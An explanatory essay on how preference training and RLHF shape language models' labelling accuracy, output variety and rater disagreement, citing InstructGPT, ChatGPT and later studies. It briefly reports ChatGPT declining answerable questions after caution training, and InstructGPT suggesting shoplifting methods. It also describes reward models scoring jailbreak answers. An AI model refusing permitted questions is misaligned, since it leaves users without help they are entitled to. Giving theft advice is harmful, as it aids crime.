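Training on preferences made the models worse at some tasks that GPT-3 could already do. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and they worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
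|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage, F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU, a translation score) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending, % correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On the first three tests, most of the drop in scores appeared with PPO, and adding pretraining text reversed most or all of it. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8, PPO alone 13.1 and PPO with pretraining text 15.2, so most of the drop came from SFT and the pretraining text hardly helped. Part of this drop may be due to format, since the test compares the model's answer with a short phrase and a correct answer loses marks if it is a full sentence. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found a severe alignment tax from SFT in newer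 models.

Strengthening the KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to where it started, did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using GPT-3 as the reference for the penalty and raising β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward also dropped sharply. With the pretraining term, a γ of 20 or more restored both scores and lowered the reward much less.

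The objective may explain this result. The KL penalty applies only to answers that the policy writes to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts involve translating from French or finding a number hidden in a long passage, so the policy can lose these abilities with hardly any increase in the penalty. A larger β also works directly against the reward, because the penalty and the reward apply to the same answers. The pretraining term covers the wide range of text from which GPT-3 acquired its abilities, and it leaves the policy freer to change how it answers customers. Ouyang and colleagues similarly concluded from the experiment that the pretraining data itself was critical.

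The KL penalty was still necessary with pretraining text in the mix. Human ratings were poor when its coefficient β was 0 or 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The mix can also bring back behaviour that the feedback had reduced, because pretraining data contains toxic text. Later work such as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also combined PPO with a pretraining term.

Later training does not always cause the same loss of performance. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than their base models do, although the reasoning models were trained differently from InstructGPT.

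### How little of the training concerned labels

Classification made up 3.5% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data, or about 1,600 prompts across the training and validation sets. Requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, open questions 12.4% and requests for ideas 11.2%. The PPO prompts had a similar mix. When a customer asked for a label, the reward came from the reward model's prediction of what a rater would like, and nobody checked the label against a correct answer.

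SFT may have involved more labelling. Raters wrote most of its prompts, and OpenAI asked them for three kinds, one of which was an instruction with several solved examples. In the paper's example, the instruction is to give the sentiment of a tweet, and the solved examples are tweets labelled "Positive" or "Negative". The team turned each set into several training items by hiding one answer at a time and leaving the others in the prompt. The raters' example answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens.

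Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, many of them classification, rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Training on these tasks had not produced the answers that customers wanted, and there is little reason to expect InstructGPT's training, which aimed at those answers, to make a model much better at labelling.

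Readers can check this against two labelling tests in the paper's appendix. SST asks whether a snippet from a film review is positive or negative. RTE asks whether a passage supports a conclusion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained an instruction but no worked examples.

| Test and model size | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
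| SST, 1.3 billion | 59.2 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| SST, 6 billion | 61.6 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 90.1 |
| SST, 175 billion | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| RTE, 1.3 billion | 52.7 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| RTE, 6 billion | 61.7 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 65.7 |
| RTE, 175 billion | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

On sentiment, the two smaller models improved greatly, and SFT alone produced nearly all of the gain. At 1.3 billion parameters, the models trained with PPO did worse than the SFT model. The team compared the probabilities of the two labels, so the gain cannot come from the tuned models just being more likely to write "positive" or "negative". But the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 93%, the same as the SFT model, when its prompt contained 15 labelled examples, so it could already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. At 175 billion parameters, the four scores differ by about two points, which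 is within the sampling error for 872 texts.

The entailment results look better for preference training. At 175 billion parameters, SFT made almost no difference, and PPO alone scored 13 points higher than the SFT model. The test has only 277 questions, so each score could easily be off by 5 or 6 points. At 1.3 billion parameters there was no clear gain. With 15 examples in the prompt, the 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 68% to 59% after PPO alone. The reward model had also started from a model tuned on entailment questions, so it might have favoured answers that draw correct inferences. Preference training may have improved one kind of label, but these results do not establish a general benefit.

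### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to a particular group of people, not to human values in general. They chose raters partly for agreeing with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement on each. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, so their own preferences shaped the data too.

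Customers influenced the training through their prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. Raters could not see what a customer wanted an answer for and had to guess.

While producing training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Given a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with similar questions, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

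To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. If two groups of people would rank a pair of answers in opposite ways, the data usually contains only one group's choice. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases, and suggest giving more weight to the preferences of minority members when a text particularly affects them.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes that raters' judgements might be meant to serve, called extension, evidence and authority. Suppose raters are asked the moderator's question of whether "Nobody asked you, go back to your cave" is abusive. Under extension, raters should answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. Under evidence, raters help the designers find something out, such as whether most people in a community would call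 the post abusive. Under authority, a representative group decides the matter, and the designers accept the decision even if they disagree.

The choice affects how a company should treat disagreement. If raters extend the designers' judgement, it makes sense to remove those who often disagree with the designers and to treat the remaining differences as noise. If raters provide evidence about a community's standards, these steps destroy the information the company wanted to collect, and the share of people who find a post abusive matters more than the majority verdict. A company that wants raters to have authority should choose them at random from the public, and has no reason to expect them to agree.

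Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because of how OpenAI selected its raters and because the researchers say they were aligning the model to their own preferences, but the fit is imperfect. OpenAI also asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify, which would be useful if their judgements were evidence. And it told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One rater could apply what they took to be OpenAI's policy, another their own view and a third their idea of public opinion. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. Because only one rater judged most comparisons, InstructGPT's data cannot show how much of the 27% disagreement came from this confusion, how much from carelessness and how much from real differences in values.

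Coyne proposes collecting separate judgements for separate qualities. Raters would provide evidence about facts when judging a medication dose, and about community standards when judging offensiveness. They would apply the company's preferences on tone, and would have authority over whether a model should take sides on politically disputed questions. Coyne concedes that this would cost more and that someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. With a single ranking, each rater makes that decision. Human feedback of the kind used for InstructGPT moves a model towards OpenAI's idea of a good answer, as about 40 contractors understood it. This matters to moderators because that idea may differ from the standards of the people who use their sites.

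### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but with slight differences in data collection. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year.

For SFT, raters (OpenAI calls them AI trainers) wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see model-written suggestions, so some of the answers may have been partly machine-written. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it with the new conversations. For the reward model, raters chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it, and had raters rank them. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

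In its announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons why ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. And in SFT, the example answers reflect what the rater knows, whereas the best answer depends on what information the model has. If a rater confidently labels a text using background knowledge the model lacks, the model may learn to sound confident without learning how to choose the right label. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT could say it didn't know an answer and then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question.

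OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the number of raters or conversations, or the instructions that raters followed. It gave no values for β or γ and did not say whether it had kept the pretraining text in the PPO stage. The announcement contains no benchmark results. InstructGPT's figures are therefore an uncertain guide to ChatGPT. For example, classification's share of ChatGPT's prompts could have been higher or lower than InstructGPT's 3.5%, because OpenAI added an unknown number of new conversations on undisclosed topics.

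## What the training objective favours in theory

OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's settings, but we can still work out which policy would score highest from the form of the objective. Without InstructGPT's pretraining term, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If training could freely set the probability of every answer to a prompt, the highest-scoring policy would have a short formula, which shows what happens to a label when raters disagree about it.

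### The highest-scoring policy

Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the policy's probability and r(y) for the reward. For one prompt, the objective is

J = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Now multiply each starting probability by e^(r(y)/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one. Call this distribution π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

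Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β × ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β × ln Z. When we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so training can raise J only by bringing the policy closer to π*. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself. For any two answers, Z cancels and the odds are

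π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose raters compare two labels, A and B, for the same text and prefer A 60% of the time. With enough comparisons, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the last factor becomes 1.5^(1/β). If the starting model gives the two labels equal probability, β = 1 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so A gets 60% of the probability. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98%. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds are more than 600 million to 1.

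The reward model correctly predicts that 60% of raters prefer A. The near-certainty comes from the small penalty for moving away from an even split. Going from an even split to always answering A raises the average reward by half the gap, about 0.20, and adds ln 2 = 0.69 of divergence. The penalty is β times this divergence, so it is 0.69 at β = 1, far more than the gain, but only 0.014 at β = 0.02.

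The starting model matters too. The table gives the probability of A under the best policy, with the same 60:40 vote.

| Starting probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.7% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 93.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 36.8% | over 99.99% |

A strong penalty preserves the starting model's preference even when most raters disagree with it, while a weak one makes the model almost certain to give the majority's label. Other settings can reproduce the 60:40 split by coincidence. For example, if the starting model gives the majority's label 20% of the time, a β of about 0.23 would produce that split. But training uses the same β for every prompt, and a text with a different vote or starting probability would need a different value.

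### Reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence to get the new odds. The starting model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior, or updated distribution.

Filtering the starting model's answers gives the same result. If the model writes A and B equally often, and a filter keeps each A with probability 0.6 and each B with probability 0.4, then 60% of the surviving answers are A, as at β = 1. At β = 0.1, each answer must pass ten such filters in a row, and an A is 58 times as likely as a B to pass them all. Training at β = 0.1 therefore counts one 60:40 vote as if it were ten independent pieces of evidence, or fifty at InstructGPT's setting.

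A posterior of 98% for A does not mean that A has a 98% chance of being the correct label, because the evidence in the calculation is about reward, not correctness. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

Their main argument is that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty makes the target of training a whole distribution, which they think explains how RLHF keeps the fluency and variety of the starting model. Later papers used the same formula to explain why variety disappears.

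### Is the narrowing built in?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective often favours mode collapse, which means settling on one answer when several are good. If two answers start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, the better one ends up more than 10^43 times as likely as the other when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. More data, more computing power or a better algorithm would not help, because the narrow distribution is the one that maximises the objective.

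If raters divide 50:50 between two labels, the reward gap is zero, and the best policy keeps the starting ratio between the labels, whatever β is, rather than moving to an even split. If a starting model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, as GPT-J did in Fei and colleagues' test, and raters were evenly divided, the optimum would keep it at 0.95.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) focus on the starting model in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They assume a perfect reward model and want the policy to reproduce the reward model's preferences, which are 60:40 in our example. The standard objective guarantees this only when β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split. If the starting model gives an answer practically no probability, the reward cannot make it likely, which they call preference collapse. The 1% row of the table is close to this case, since at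 β = 1, A ends up with 1.5% although most raters prefer it.

They then sampled pairs of answers to real prompts. The starting versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. This may be because the answers differed in length, a problem that one-word labels mostly avoid.

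The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that favours variety, so that the best policy gives A a probability of 60% whatever the starting model. But that policy also assigns probability to meaningless text. With the new term, OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. A second version applies the term only to answers that are plausible under the starting model. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from a match.

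*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the best policy, which therefore cannot collapse onto a single answer. This seems to contradict the argument above, but the disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. The proof rules out a probability of zero, but not a very small one. In our example, label B keeps a probability of about one in 640 million at β = 0.02, so a dataset of ordinary size would almost certainly not contain it.

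Papers disagree more substantially about the cause of the collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the divergence. Standard training weights the divergence by the policy's own probabilities (reverse KL), so a policy is penalised little for leaving out answers that the target distribution includes. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this common explanation holds when a model is too simple to fit the target distribution. But a language model can represent any split between two labels, and in our example the target already gives one label 98%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising the average reward. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune its strength.

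Training can also stop before it reaches the optimum. A policy moving from 50% towards 98% passes through 60%, and stopping there would match the raters. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, but it leaves the target unchanged, and the right stopping point would differ between prompts.

Some early work controlled the distance directly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how Ziegler and colleagues could choose a target divergence and let a controller raise β when the policy had moved too far and lower it when the policy had moved too little. This does not protect labels much, because going from an even split between two one-word labels to complete certainty about one adds only 0.69 nats of divergence, which can easily fit within a target meant for whole paragraphs.

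On balance, GX-Chen and colleagues are right that, at the low values of β OpenAI reported, the objective's optimum turns a narrow majority into near-certainty. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) found in controlled runs that how much of this effect reaches a finished model depends on the length of training as well as on β.

### Raters with different aims

A 60:40 vote can mean that every rater was unsure, or that two groups of raters were sure and disagreed. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases, because its input contains the prompt and the answer but nothing about the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but is missing from that input, such as who the rater was and which instructions they followed.

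A reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This has been proved for unlimited data and pairs drawn at random. With two labels, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three it may not be.

Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank the labels for a post as "abusive", then "rude", then "acceptable", and the other 49 rank them "rude", "acceptable", "abusive". Then 51% of raters prefer "abusive" to either alternative, so it wins 51% of its comparisons. But "rude" wins 49% of its comparisons with "abusive" and all of its comparisons with "acceptable", an average of 74.5%. The reward model therefore gives "rude" the highest score, and at β = 0.1 a policy that initially gave the three labels equal probability would choose "rude" almost every time.

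Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its users' choices. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority a little but hurts the poorer students a lot. If 80% of comparisons favoured leaving the grant out, the best policy at β = 0.1 would favour omitting it by about a million to one, assuming the original model was equally likely to mention or omit it.

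When the hidden differences are random noise of the same kind for every answer, the fitted scores still rank answers by their average value to people, despite the pooling. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone. The paper does not treat this as purely a defect, since a rule that gave full weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate. Borda count also gives raters who want to influence the model a reason to misreport their preferences.

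A test of the idea used a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Reward models trained on these choices scored answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25% for the model trained on both. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model did no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer, while the model trained on both picked it 68% of the time.

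This experiment tests only the reward model, because nobody trained a policy on the scores. The team then had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, which had hidden a disagreement in the data. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut the combined model's failures to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%.

### How many token choices change

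If preference training pushed every uncertain choice towards certainty, we should see it in the probabilities of individual tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had tuned models answer 1,000 requests. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the same request and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. For Llama 2 and its chat version, that token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

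Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of the tokens the tuned model produced were outside the base model's three most likely options. Many of these were words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a style of answering and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

These figures do not isolate the effect of RLHF. Llama 2's chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF, but the tuned models in the other two pairs had gone through SFT alone and had similar shares of shifted tokens. SFT can evidently produce a shift of this size without RLHF.

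The method is also poorly suited to detecting changes in labels. It records ranks, so a label whose probability rises from 60% to 98% counts as unchanged. If the base model's two most likely tokens were both labels, they could swap places and the new top choice would still be within the base model's top three. The differences were also largest near the start of an answer, where a label usually appears, so two models can agree on more than nine tokens in ten and still give a moderator different labels.

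### Output variety, stage by stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, examined each stage of training separately. RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were less varied. Comparing RLHF with SFT shows the effect of the preference stage more directly than comparing it with a base model would. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) also found that RLHF reduced variety in most settings. In that paper, an objective that maximises variety subject to a minimum quality did better than RLHF on both quality and variety, so good answers do not require as much loss of variety as RLHF causes.

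Newer measurements suggest that SFT is at least as important. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed models through successive post-training stages, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. The table shows how much the wording varies among answers to the same prompt, adjusted for length, in the line of models trained to answer directly. Higher numbers mean more variety. The last row averages eight tasks, five of which appear above it, and leaves out the paper's reasoning tests.

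| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Summaries of news (CNN/DM) | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Summaries of news (XSum) | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Stories | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Questions about values (PRISM) | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average of eight tasks | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

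Across these eight tasks, SFT accounts for about 0.10 of the average loss of 0.14, and DPO for less than 0.01. XSum fits the theory best, because its largest drop came at the DPO stage. On CNN/DM, the large drop came at the SFT stage, and DPO reversed part of it. In a second line of models, trained to reason before answering, DPO raised the average slightly, from 1.00 to 1.04. The formula for the optimum starts from the SFT model, so it cannot explain narrowing that SFT caused.

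Variety of wording is also only loosely related to a label distribution, because a model can phrase one verdict in a hundred ways or split evenly between a bare "yes" and a bare "no". *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. The worked example concerns next-token predictions.

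Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, measured something closer to labels. They took the probabilities that 120 pairs of base and aligned models gave to options such as "accept" and "reject", and checked how well these tracked 10,050 decisions by people in games of several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, however, the aligned models won about four comparisons for every one they lost, and in choices between lotteries they won about two for every one they lost. Narrowing alone does not readily explain this reversal. They think that aligned models predict what people approve of, and that this matches what people do better in simple situations than in long interactions. Their comparison covers all of post-training, so it cannot show which step caused the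 change.

### Where trained models miss the optimum

The formula describes the result of training to the optimum, but real runs stop earlier. It implies that with β = 0 the model would give only the highest-scoring answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared runs at β = 0 and β = 0.05 using GRPO, a later variant of PPO. The two settings produced a similar balance between gains on the new task and losses on others, with exceptions involving Llama models and one instruction-following task. The experiment measured forgetting, not variety, but it suggests that β matters less in a short run than at the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit.

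Training can also go past the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, giving both answers the same reward and any other answer none. A program checked the answers, so errors in human feedback could not affect the result. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum keeps the starting ratio between the two numbers. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β, the model ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. Chance may play a part, because the model learns only from answers it happens to write, and a number it stops writing gets no further reward.

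In another of their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model hardly narrowed the range of a chat model's answers. The average number of distinct answers to a creative question was 4.0 before training and 3.9 or 4.0 after, depending on the algorithm, a difference well within the margin of error. The answers became slightly less varied in meaning and more varied in wording.

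The derivation also sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on stories and advertisements can change how it labels a post. For most of InstructGPT's comparisons, only one rater judged each pair, so the reward model's training data rarely included a 60:40 vote on any single pair. Its estimate of the split had to come from single choices on similar prompts, and could have been well off before PPO began.

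## 2023: did human feedback make ChatGPT a more accurate classifier?

We can work out from the training objective how probability moves between labels, but we need experiments to find out whether the labels become more accurate. Social scientists wanted to know because labelling thousands of tweets or news articles by hand is slow and expensive. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, the same labelling job that the study's research assistants had already done.

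### ChatGPT against crowd workers

The 6,183 texts were newspaper articles about content moderation, tweets about it from 2020–21 and from January 2023, and tweets by members of the US Congress. The tasks were to decide:

- whether a text was relevant to content moderation (or, for the Congress tweets, to politics)
- which of six topics it was about
- whether it supported repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation
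- whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution
- which of 14 policy frames it used, if any.

ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and the crowd workers got the instructions written for the research assistants. ChatGPT saw no worked examples.

On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. ChatGPT cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth as much as the crowd workers. Two crowd workers gave a text the same label 56% of the time, and two research assistants did so 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% of the time, or 97% with a setting that makes its output less random.

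The agreement figures measure only how repeatable ChatGPT's labels are, because both runs came from the same model. A model that called every tweet relevant would agree with itself 100% of the time. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the research assistants, and counted only texts on which both assistants had agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. Even so, ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance, a choice between two labels, ranged from 83% on the Congress tweets to 59% on the tweets from 2023. It often mislabelled tweets about the suspension of particular users, which the team attributed to the lack of examples in the prompt.

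The experiment shows that a finished chat model can beat crowd workers, but not which part of its training made this possible. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes a later comparison on five labelling tasks in which open models such as FLAN also beat crowd workers and came close to ChatGPT. FLAN was trained on the task collection of the same name, without any preferences between answers, so human feedback was evidently not necessary to beat crowd workers.

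### From davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo

Ye and colleagues came closer to separating the training steps. They gave 21 datasets, covering nine kinds of language task, to six OpenAI models.

| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | None (the GPT-3 base model) |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | SFT on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had marked 7 out of 7 |
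| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Ordinary text and billions of lines of computer code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | The same kind of SFT as text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model fitted to human comparisons |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat |

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate model-written answers chosen using human ratings, so the model had already learned from a form of human feedback before OpenAI added PPO to produce text-davinci-003. Comparing the two models shows what PPO adds to a model that raters have already influenced.

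Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes answers more human-like but weakens a model on some tasks. In their summary, text-davinci-003 was about as good as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two, sentiment classification and sentence matching (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing). The table gives their results on these and other tasks, averaged over three prompts. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

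| Test | 002, no examples | 003, no examples | 002, three examples | 003, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 92.0 | 91.5 | 87.3 | 85.7 |
| Laptop reviews (sentiment towards one feature) | 86.4 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Restaurant reviews (the same task) | 91.4 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| MRPC (sentence matching, news) | 72.7 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 68.5 |
| QQP (sentence matching, questions) | 63.0 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
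| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 52.6 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| SNLI (the same task) | 47.4 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage, F1) | 78.4 | 67.2 | 82.9 | 89.6 |

These scores do not support the summary. Without examples, the two models are half a point apart on IMDB. On MRPC, text-davinci-003 is 2.6 points behind, which is less than its score varies between prompts. On QQP, the other sentence-matching test, text-davinci-003 is 18 points ahead.

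The laptop reviews are weaker evidence of harm than they seem, because most of the fall in scores came with SFT. Scores fell from 92.9 for code-davinci-002 to 86.4 for text-davinci-002, after SFT, and to 83.8 for text-davinci-003, after PPO. The drop with PPO amounts to eight or nine of the 331 reviews, and it disappears when the prompt includes three examples.

The sample sizes also differ. To save money on OpenAI's service, Ye and colleagues tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on 100 texts per dataset, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and the last two models on whole datasets. A score of 93% on 100 texts could easily be off by five points. Given three examples, davinci got 96 of its 100 laptop reviews right, while text-davinci-003 scored 86% on the full set. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but an easy batch of 100 reviews could.

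Across the seven labelling tests in the table (all except SQuAD), text-davinci-003 scores 6 points higher on average than text-davinci-002 without examples. With three examples, text-davinci-002 is ahead by an average of 0.1 points. PPO seems to have helped the model understand the task, which examples can also do. If PPO had taught the model more about whether one sentence follows from another, text-davinci-003's 20-point lead on SNLI should have remained when examples were added.

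The base model's scores changed even more. On MRPC, davinci scored 32% without examples and 68% with three, and every output was readable. A model would get exactly these scores if it answered "no" to all 100 pairs without examples and "yes" to all 100 with three. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC match, so always answering "yes" gets a model most of the way to the tuned models' scores.

### Right answers in the wrong form

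On SQuAD, text-davinci-003 trails by 11 points without examples and leads by nearly 7 with three. The marking is one likely reason. One of the dataset's questions asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in Lourdes in 1858, and the reference answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". Suppose a model writes "The Virgin Mary allegedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous". Ignoring "the", as SQuAD's marking does, three of its eight words are in the reference, so precision is 3/8 and recall is 3/3:

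F1 = 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) = 0.55

The answer is correct but gets little more than half marks, and it gets none under SQuAD's stricter measure, which requires an exact match. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored 43% on that measure and text-davinci-002 scored 65%. With three examples, they scored 78% and 77%. Ye and colleagues attribute gpt-3.5-turbo's lower score without examples to its long answers. Its F1 rose from 55 to 80 once examples showed it that a short phrase was enough. The scores of text-davinci-003 follow the same pattern.

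Text-davinci-002's scores were also erratic. Its F1 on SQuAD was 78 with no examples in the prompt, 59 with one and 83 with three. A researcher who tested only one-example prompts would have concluded that PPO raised F1 by almost 30 points.

Format can also lower a model's score when the answer is a single word. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, found that text-davinci-003 called many IMDB reviews "neutral", which counted as an error because the dataset has only positive and negative reviews. Comparing only the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" would have given each of these reviews a usable label. The team suspects that the model learned a different set of sentiment labels during instruction tuning, which would make these errors a result of SFT.

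### Edited texts

A classifier can score well on a standard test and still fail when someone changes the text slightly. Chen and colleagues made 66 kinds of edit to the same 21 datasets and found that text-davinci-003's average performance fell by up to 36% on inference tasks and 44% on sentiment. With no examples in the prompt, adding an irrelevant sentence to MultiNLI's texts cut the model's accuracy from 64% to 34%, about the same as guessing among three labels.

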